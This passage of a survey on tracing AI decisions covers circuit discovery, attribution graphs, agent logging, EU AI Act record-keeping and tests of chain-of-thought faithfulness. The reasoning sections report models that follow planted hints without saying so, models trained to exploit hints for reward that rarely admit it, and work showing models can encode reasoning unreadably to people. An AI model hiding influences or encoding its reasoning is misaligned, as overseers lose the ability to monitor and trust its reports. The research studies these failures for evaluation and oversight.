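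Gao and colleagues then found the channel for the type of quotation mark in a four-layer sparse model, changed it from "double" to "single", and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model predict a colon at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. They describe these two cases as preliminary.

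Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's own weights. They replace a weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A pairs with the matching row of B to form an intermediate unit. The unit reads from a few channels through A and writes to a few through B, so an evaluator can ablate it like any other node.

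In one GPT-2 small matrix, circuits made of these units needed fewer edges than those from rival methods on all four tasks tested. Exact factorisations with dense A and B needed more edges, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix. The method also worked on one matrix of a model with 27 billion parameters.

When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small, the small errors added up and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but used about 140 times as much text.

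About 68% of the weights in both models were zero, a far smaller share than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the match does not extend to those models. Yan and colleagues also measure sufficiency against the replacement, not the original. A circuit with few edges may still be hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues inspected six highly ranked units in a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers or quantities.

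### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead explains one output on one prompt, using a more readable replacement for the model. The researchers train a large set of features to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers. Features are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each one reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. This set of features is called a cross-layer transcoder. The replacement model uses the features in place of the original neurons and keeps the original attention layers.

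The replacement makes mistakes, so for each prompt they add error terms that make up the difference. They also fix the attention weights at the values from the original run. With these corrections, the outputs match exactly. The effect of one feature on another is now a simple product:

effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

An attribution graph shows the features active on a prompt and the effects between them. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input.

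In one example, an 18-layer model is given the name of a made-up organisation and the start of its acronym, "National Digital Analytics Group (N", and completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for putting their first letter in the right place. These lead to a feature for saying "DAG", and then to the output. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym that already has its N.

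Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released software for making such graphs, describes them as revealing a model's steps only partially. There are several gaps:

- Without the corrections, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same next token on 50% of test prompts. These were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens the model predicted with high confidence.
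- The error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph contains no explanation of where they come from.
- A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.
- The graph includes what a head copied but not why it read from that position. "National" has almost no effect in the example, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the heads read.

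The last gap would be serious for the string-closing circuit. A graph with fixed attention could show the type of quotation mark passing to the final token, but would leave out the "quote detector" that makes the head read from the right place.

An exact match on one prompt also doesn't make the graph faithful. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. The results generally agree, with some deviations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a failure in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour. An evaluator would see the right inputs and output, but not the steps in between.

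Tracing a circuit may not always require a separate set of features. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly.

### Automating the search

Most search programs start again for every behaviour. Khadka trained a single policy by trial and reward to prune GPT-2 small for twelve behaviours. These were four versions each of three tasks: identifying the recipient of a gift, choosing a later year, and completing the documentation of a function. The program first ranks the edges by an estimate of their importance and keeps the top 3,000. The policy then removes edges in batches until it stops. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if the faithfulness score f drops below a target:

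f = 1 − KL ÷ KL_cut

KL measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and KL_cut is that distance when every edge is removed. This score compares only outputs, so it measures fidelity in the sense used so far.

After brief extra training on each, the policy also found circuits for seven behaviours outside its original training. For the six with known components, even the circuits it found without extra training contained most or all of those components. Removing these circuits destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size didn't work.

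Here is how its circuits compare with those from ACDC, an older program that tests edges one at a time:

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: f | Learned policy: edges | Learned policy: f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | 84 | 0.94 | 464 | 0.98 |
| Identifying the recipient | 211 | 0.90 | 1,123 | 0.96 |
| Function documentation | 502 | 0.94 | 725 | 0.89 |
| Matching a pronoun to a name (new) | 67 | 0.94 | 390 | 0.99 |
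| Naming a country's capital (new) | 113 | 0.72 | 650 | 0.89 |

ACDC found a smaller circuit that met the target of 0.9 on nine of the ten behaviours compared, but it never reached the target on the capitals behaviour. The policy needs about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 19,900 for ACDC. However, training the policy took about 600,000 runs, and the extra training for each new behaviour took another 40,000. Khadka claims only that a program can learn a search procedure and reuse it, not that this saves runs overall.

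Khadka left out induction, the well-studied ability to continue a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit for it needed a pool of about 16,000 edges. When the search succeeds, researchers still have to work out what the several hundred remaining edges do.

### A web agent that uses elements that aren't there

Each circuit so far explains a single prediction. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried the same kinds of tools on an agent. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model, tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the possible actions on the current page, and the model had to choose one. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list.

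In one case, the agent had to find a particular used car. The prompt listed the possible actions, including clicking a "Shop" link, but the agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. When the agent made such errors, it was often following a plausible plan that the page didn't support. The study examined why the model used something that wasn't listed. It did not test pages with hidden or false information.

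A linear probe predicted the error before the model wrote anything, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. Aghzal and colleagues then used a probe's weights to edit the activations as the model began to name the page element. At best, this corrected 85% of the invented actions and turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. If these rates held for all actions, the share of invented ones would fall from 32.6% to about 10%.

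This correction is useful, but it isn't a trace of the error. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the text format of the action list, both the probe and the edits became much less effective, so the probe had learned something about the format as well as the error.

They also looked for the components responsible but found no small circuit. Amplifying single feed-forward layers or adding noise to single heads could cause errors, but these looked different from the natural ones. One edit produced a meaningless string of characters where the agent would normally have invented a sensible-looking search box. The best combination of changes to heads and feed-forward layers corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions, and features from a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help.

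Aghzal and colleagues found that corrupting the action list changed the model's choice much more than corrupting the task description did, so the list plays a causal role. But they couldn't determine which property of a list leads to an invented action. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its record of past actions when the list was corrupted. The same kind of action could therefore come from the current observation or from that record, so a circuit found on one set of steps might be wrong for the others.

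The comparison that pruning relies on is also hard to set up. For the string-closing task, Gao and colleagues could change only one quotation mark. But when Aghzal and colleagues removed the chosen action from a list, the model invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs were on different pages with different histories.

Aghzal and colleagues point out that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The string-closing trace covers a single prediction, but an agent writes many tokens for each action, and each action changes the page and the history it reads next. To trace how an agent reached its result, an evaluator would need to explain every step that mattered, what each step added to the history, and how later steps used it.

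## Logs and written reasoning as records of a decision

By the time someone asks why a web agent clicked a link, the page and the agent's prompt have changed, so the evaluator needs a record made at the moment of the click. Ordinary software can keep a log, which is a list of events with their details. A language model can also write out its reasoning before it acts. Both are much easier to read than a hidden vector, but either can leave out what caused the action.

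### What a log of one step needs

To reconstruct one step of an agent with memory, an evaluator needs:

- the observation as the system received it, with a mark on any value that software filled in
- the memory state that the system read, and the one it wrote
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the random seed, if chance played a part in choosing the action
- the action and its result

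Here is an invented entry for a robot at a junction. Some steps earlier it passed an arrow, which it can no longer see.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and step | run 207, step 14 |
| Model | junction-net 3.2, file digest 9f2c41e1 |
| Previous action | forward |
| Observation | wall ahead, openings left and right, all sensors working |
| Memory read | eight numbers, saved in full |
| Memory written | eight numbers, saved in full |
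| Action probabilities | left 0.70, right 0.30 |
| Random draw | 0.82, from seed 41 |
| Action | turn right |
| Result | moved one square, no reward |

The robot's software turns left if the draw is below 0.70 and right otherwise, so the robot turned right by chance, although its policy favoured left. If the log had omitted the probabilities and the draw, an evaluator might have searched the memory for a reason to turn right and come up with a false one.

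The evaluator can also load the same model, give it the saved memory and observation, and check that it produces the same probabilities and new memory. If it doesn't, the entry is incomplete or wrong. Without the saved memory, the evaluator would have to re-run the robot from step 1.

The entry doesn't show why the policy gave "left" a probability of 0.70, or what the eight numbers in the memory mean. An earlier entry may record that the arrow pointed left, but the robot could have lost that information and favoured left for another reason. To find out whether the arrow mattered, the evaluator has to change the memory and run the step again, which a good log makes possible. For example, the evaluator could substitute a state saved from a run in which the arrow pointed right.

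*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system, which describe how it ran, from records about it, such as risk assessments and training manuals. It also separates what software records automatically from what a person has to enter, such as the reason for a code change. Its survey of 100 practitioners found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed on them, so an evaluator should be more careful with the fields people fill in.

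### Whether the record identifies the system

The log entry identifies the model by a name, "Junction-net 3.2", and by a digest. Somebody could later attach the name to a different file. The digest is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so in practice it changes whenever the contents do. Azarang calls the first kind of reference nominal and the second content-addressed, and has examined which kind ordinary records of software agents contain.

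Azarang describes provenance, traceability and justifiability as three levels of record. Provenance concerns where something came from, and justifiability concerns whether the evidence warranted a step. A check can block a release only at the level of justifiability. The study began with a release system that had tests and a gate to block bad releases. The field that should have identified the tested system was empty in all fourteen evidence records for one build, and none of the release system's own checks detected this.

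Identifying an agent takes more than a digest of its code. Its behaviour also depends on the model version, instructions, tools, retrieval settings, runtime configuration and environment, and each of these can change separately. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for building and releasing software and 27 for hosting models and agents. The table counts the platforms that keep each record by default:

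| Record kept by default | Release platforms (20) | Model and agent platforms (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the released file or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where the release came from | 0 | 11 |
| Numbered or named version of the agent's whole setup, or most of it | – | 16 |
| Content-addressed identity of the whole setup | 0 | 0 |

The default records therefore often show which version number was in use, and sometimes who approved it, but they can't show that the agent someone tested is the one that later acted. On one platform, for example, a team's routing rules can change which model answers requests while the deployment keeps the same identity.

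Azarang also checked 30 public code repositories, 15 of which use tools meant to tie each released file to evidence about how it was built. Azarang couldn't check this link for eight of the 15 from their release pages, mostly because the pages offered only source code. Five of the other seven had the complete link between file and evidence.

The survey relies on vendors' documentation, which may differ from what their platforms do. Language models graded the evidence under a single author's rules, and the two rounds agreed on only 78 of 108 main grades for the agent platforms. The central result is better supported than that figure suggests, because the second round, done without access to the first, also found no platform that kept a content-addressed identity by default.

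These are records of releases, so they are relevant only to the "model" row of the robot's log. The problem is also much smaller for a small system. Azarang notes that a digest of the source is enough if the model is fixed, the instructions are stored with the code, the tools don't change and the system retrieves nothing while running. A three-node controller in a single file meets these conditions.

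### The record-keeping duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must provide a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. They must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to monitoring it after it goes on the market, and to monitoring its operation.

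Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes that the act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for everything else.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the act and set new dates. Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the duty only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For some products, the Commission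 may limit the duty where other EU law gives at least equivalent protection.

The article requires a system to record events but doesn't mention internal computation. A robot might well comply by logging every observation, turn and collision, without saving any memory states. An evaluator could use that log to find out when the robot went wrong, but would have to examine its internal computation to find out how.

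### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is text that works towards an answer step by step. Unlike a log, this text becomes input to the model as it continues, so it can affect the answer as well as record how the model reached it. Researchers test for this effect by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning affected its answers on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three sentences had no effect on the answer.

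In the error test, researchers replaced one sentence of the model's written reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the population own at least four. Without the error, the model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. Changing the second figure to 20% in the inserted sentence clearly affected the answer. The model arrived at 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead.

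The scores below run from 0 to 1. Each is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where Lanham and colleagues cut or corrupted the text:

| Questions | Cutting the text | Inserting an error | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
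| Easy science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the easy science questions, the model almost always reached the same answer whatever happened to the text. On algebra, its answers depended heavily on the text. On the logic questions, the text often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can rely on its written reasoning without benefiting much from it.

Two further tests checked whether the model used the text in hidden ways. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, so the model didn't seem to be storing information in its choice of words.

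Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, and that models' reasoning was less faithful on easier addition problems. This is probably because a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can find the answer without it. However, these tests measure only that reliance, so a model that settled on its answer early and then described its reasons accurately would still score badly.

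The way a model sets out its reasoning can also affect how faithfully that reasoning reflects its decision. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied adapted versions of both tests to models that split a question into smaller ones. These models needed more of their reasoning to reach the same final answer, and corrupting it changed their answers more often.

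### Planting a hint

Even when a model relies on its text, the text may leave out something else that influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers plant an influence themselves. They ask a question once as it stands and again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention it. The score is

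acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (answers the hint changed)

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models. The two smallest have seven and nine billion parameters, and the largest has 685 billion. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its number of parameters did, so an evaluator can't assume that a small model's reasoning is more faithful. This is compatible with the results of Lanham and colleagues, who measured how much models relied on their written reasoning, whereas Young measured what models left out of it.

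Young compares these results with those of Chen and colleagues in 2025, who gave two models the same types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

The percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints from a professor, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

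Many of these models produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer. In 11.8%, they appeared in neither. An evaluator who stores only the answers will miss most of the evidence.

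Young suggests in *Lie to Me* that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. Keyword counts can't support this claim, because a model might write that a professor favours B and then work through the question without indicating that the opinion affected its choice. The professor's hint has the second-lowest acknowledgement rate of the six types in *Lie to Me*, but is the most transparent in the keyword study.

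### An agent trained to describe its own state

In all these tests, the model can see the whole question. In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents that see only part of their world to describe their state in writing at every step.

The agent moves through a 9×9 grid and sees a 5×5 area in front of it. Some objects turn into other objects when the agent brings them together, but the agent isn't told these rules or the goal. It gets a reward only if it succeeds. The reward is 1 − 0.9t ÷ 243, where t is the number of steps taken, so success at step 81 earns 0.70.

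A small transformer condenses the history into a vector, and one part of the network reads this vector to choose the action. Nasir and colleagues added another part that reads the same vector and fills in a template with five lines:

1. the agent's position and direction
2. the goal
3. the current subgoal
4. the last action, and whether it brought the agent closer to success
5. what the agent is carrying

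The template has 90 tokens, of which 24 vary. During training, the simulator supplies the correct words from its complete information, and the network is penalized for predicting the wrong ones. The exception is "closer" or "farther", which is based on the network's own estimate of future reward. The correct word is "closer" if this estimate rises after a move.

Nasir and colleagues compared these agents with otherwise identical ones on 60 tasks, 15 of each type, using ten random seeds:

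| Task | What the agent has to do | Effect of training on descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | reach or hold an object already on the grid | little, since both agents succeed |
| Go-hold | make the object first, then reach or hold it | higher scores on all 15 tasks |
| Beside | make an object and put it next to another | higher scores on 40% of tasks, and neither agent solves the rest |
| Align | line up two objects along the way to make another | none, since neither agent succeeds |

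Training agents to predict only the goal and subgoal didn't help much. On one go-hold task, these agents scored only about 0.1 on average, while agents that described just their position and last action did well. The full descriptions also made it easier for a probe to read facts from the network's vector, such as whether the target was in view.

Nasir and colleagues describe the output as a readable account of what the agent believes. They don't test whether the description influences the action, and the design rules out any direct influence. The network produces the description and the action separately from the same vector, so deleting the part that writes the description after training would not change any action. Learning to write descriptions did change the network's weights and therefore its behaviour, but the finished text is closer to the output of a built-in probe than to a step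 in producing the action.

The text can also contain facts the agent has no evidence for. The network learns to name the true goal whether or not the agent has seen anything that reveals it. If an agent trains on only one task, the goal never changes, and the network can memorise that line. To test whether the agent uses a fact in the description, an evaluator would have to edit the shared vector until the text changed from, say, "holding a key" to "holding nothing", and check whether the agent went back for the key.

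### When to trust the text

The case for using written reasoning as evidence is strongest on long tasks. A transformer produces each token with a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with many dependent steps may not fit into one pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in later passes. The algebra results fit this explanation, as does Okcu and colleagues' finding that their agent's moves tended to follow reasoning text swapped in from another decision. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be very informative for monitoring even when it is unfaithful. For monitoring, the text has to reveal dangerous behaviour often enough, but it doesn't have to describe the full computation.

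A model can use a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its reasoning. Young reports that Chen and colleagues studied models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward, and found that they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An evaluator can test an influence that the reasoning mentions, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the influence was absent.

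An evaluator can learn more from the text when the text is also the agent's memory. Suppose a language model controls the robot at the junction and starts each step with only its written notes and the current observation. If the notes contain "the arrow pointed left", the evaluator can change "left" to "right", run the step again and see whether the robot turns the other way. Any information the agent carries over from earlier steps must be in those notes, unless the agent left it in its surroundings, for instance by driving close to one wall.

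The notes could still contain the information in a form people can't read. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text that people can't interpret. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this in their rewording test, but they ran it on a model from 2023. An evaluator can repeat the test on a current agent by rewording its notes between steps without changing their plain meaning, then checking whether its actions change.

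## Checking a trace against the system and with human readers

A trace can be complete and readable but still wrong. The tree may describe a slightly different policy from the system's, the circuit may be an artifact of the pruning program, and the written reasoning may leave out a hint that the system used. An evaluator therefore has to test the trace against the system. Finding out whether people can use the trace requires separate experiments with human readers.

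### From matching actions to predicting interventions

The weakest test compares the trace's actions with the system's on ordinary runs. Here is an invented example. A decision tree picks the same action as a robot's network on 99% of steps. If the disagreements are independent, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 63% of such runs contain at least one step that the tree gets wrong. For a 95% chance of a clean run, agreement per step has to be about 99.95%. To establish that figure with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 6,000 independent steps without a single disagreement.

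Disagreements are often not independent. Suppose each run has 100 steps and one junction, and the tree turns the wrong way at every junction. It still agrees with the network on 99% of steps but fails in every run. Koul and colleagues' Breakout machine made this kind of error when it lost the button press. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of whole runs that match.

Unusual inputs test a trace more strictly than ordinary ones. A tiger agent might follow the lead-by-two rule but open the left-hand door after 20 growls if neither side is ahead by two. A pair of growls cancels out with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255. The agent is still undecided after ten pairs with probability 0.255¹⁰, or about once in 860,000 door openings, so an ordinary log would almost certainly not contain the exception. An evaluator who alternates left and right growls will find it after 20 growls.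 For circuits, researchers can search for such inputs automatically. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cites a method that finds inputs on which published circuits and the full model diverge.

The agent that runs Bayes' rule and the one that runs the plan graph always act alike, so the evaluator has to change something inside them to tell them apart. The Bayes agent must use the growl's reliability, 0.85, in its calculation. If the evaluator changes that number to 0.65, the agent should wait for a larger lead before opening a door. The plan-graph agent contains no such number. Correctly predicting the new action before the evaluator makes the change is a much stronger test of a trace than matching old actions, but it supports the trace only for the changes the evaluator tried.

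### Planting a mechanism and looking for it

Nobody knows the correct mechanism of an ordinary trained network to compare a trace with, so researchers build networks whose mechanism they already know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then run a circuit-finding program on the transformer and compare the circuit it finds with the code. *TracrBench* (2024) supplies 121 programs with their compiled transformers. Language models wrote many of the programs, because such programs are hard to write by hand.

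Compiled transformers don't look much like trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 transformers that are closer to ordinary trained ones, which researchers trained to follow the circuits of compiled transformers. They have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled versions usually have one or two. Some heads therefore lie outside the circuit, and a search program can wrongly include them.

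*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) plants a behaviour in a real language model. During extra training, examples of the behaviour can change only a reserved set of added units, while all other examples can change every unit. Any circuit for the behaviour should therefore lie inside the reserved set, and the researchers check this by ablation. They still don't know which of the reserved units the circuit uses.

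For one behaviour in GPT-2 small, identifying the recipient of a gift, researchers have a circuit that others worked out by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares the output of search programs with the attention heads in that circuit. Here are four of the programs:

| Program | Score when copying activations | Score when ablating everything else | Share of published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
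| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |

Three programs got a perfect score on the first test while missing at least a third of the heads in the published circuit. The one that found the most heads did much worse than the other two on the ablation test. The programs may have missed heads that matter, or the published circuit may include heads that the behaviour doesn't need. An evaluator could tell which if the circuit had been planted.

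The score that a program uses to choose between circuits may also be the problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* separately examines whether a score can rank the worse of two available circuits of the same size above the better one.

Recovering a planted mechanism is the strongest of these tests, but it tests the method, not the particular trace. A method that finds every compiled circuit may still fail on a network that learned a messier solution. Koul and colleagues ran a weaker version of the test on small POMDPs, where they knew the smallest machine for each task but not how the network had solved it.

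### When several explanations pass

A trace that passes may have rivals that pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens by using networks so small that they could check the candidates exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned the function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A system can compute XOR by different routes, such as:

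(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed, layer by layer, every logic gate consistent with each neuron's activations. This produced 45,543 complete readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

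In the algorithm-first search, the researchers started with a formula and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They kept a match only if swapping those neurons' values between runs always changed the output as the formula predicted (an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%). They counted 56 formulas for XOR that could fit into a network of this depth and tried two of them. Both had perfect matches, 159 in total.

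The median number of explanations rose quickly with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, it went from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to a formula. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

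The circuit counts exaggerate how many different explanations there are, because two circuits that differ by one connection count as two explanations, and a circuit only has to be sufficient. The result for the formulas is harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly in the same network.

Later studies looked for the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to one behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the model that some different sets of connections must add up to nearly the same output. If the model scores its answer clearly above the alternatives, the small difference in output doesn't change the answer.

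How much this matters depends on whether the rival circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different parts were functionally interchangeable in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven choices in the analysis, all of them defensible, produced circuits that were not interchangeable. In that case, two competent auditors could give different explanations of the same model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

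One response is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, with a causal justification for anything left out. They also discuss a proposal to test each explanation against many criteria.

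The other reply is to accept several explanations if they serve a stated purpose. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but give the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict when a robot will stop could likewise use any explanation that predicts it. But an engineer who wants to repair the robot by editing a neuron needs to know where the computation happens. Accepting several explanations also means giving up the claim that each is a faithful trace, since the network can't follow all the conflicting routes at once.

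### Why searching for the smallest circuit is hard

The XOR network has 18 connections, which form 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subsets, and a computer can try them all. With five neurons in each hidden layer, there are 40 connections and about a trillion subsets, so Méloux and colleagues had to skip the circuits that kept most of the network. For the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, the number of subsets has more than 9,600 digits. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi and colleagues in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, which found that enumerating all circuits is intractable in complex models. They add that some of these questions may have no settled answer because they are so hard.

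Search programs therefore take shortcuts, such as testing one edge at a time. The same shortcut worked for redundant inputs in a decision tree because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when an input is added, but circuits lack this property. The TopKLoRA researchers note that a planted set may include units that suppress the behaviour once the rest of the added units are gone, so the whole set can fail a test that part of it passes. A program that removes one part at a time may stop at a circuit where removing any single part does harm, even though removing two parts together would have worked.

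An evaluator can check a small finite-state controller without sampling. To compare two five-node versions of the tiger agent, the evaluator starts both at their first nodes, follows each possible growl, and records every pair of nodes they reach. There are at most 25 pairs. If both machines take the same action in every pair they can reach, they will act alike on every sequence of growls, however long. This proves perfect fidelity, which no number of matching runs can do. It doesn't prove faithfulness, and a small system can still have rival explanations, as the XOR network does, although the evaluator can at least count them in a system that small.

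### When an intervention creates its own route

Interventions are stronger evidence than matching actions, but an intervention can also switch on a route that the system never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input, x, to its output through the unit h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x but does not affect the output. The unit h₂, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, could change the output but is zero in every run.

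Suppose x is 5 in run A and 1 in run B. Copying h₃ from A into B gives the hidden state (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as expected. Suppose an evaluator instead copies the sum h₁ + h₂ from A and keeps the difference h₁ − h₂ from B. The sum is 5 and the difference is 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is again the expected one, 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the signal never passes through h₁ or h₂ in a normal run.

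Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". They copied activations from sentences with the names in the opposite order, aiming to make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". To find what to copy, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction, meaning a weighted combination of activations, to have the intended effect on the output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for "Mary", where more than 100% means that the preference reversed:

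| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

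The disconnected part of a direction is the part that, like h₁, no later computation uses. When Makelov and colleagues removed this part, the direction in the feed-forward layer lost most of its effect, but the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. They concluded that the first direction was an "interpretability illusion" and the second was genuine. They found illusory directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that these directions have little to do with what the layer learned.

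Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information across many units. They also note that the direction in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. The preference for an answer can fall by half without changing the answer, for instance when its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components often contribute to the same answer and three such effects together would change it.

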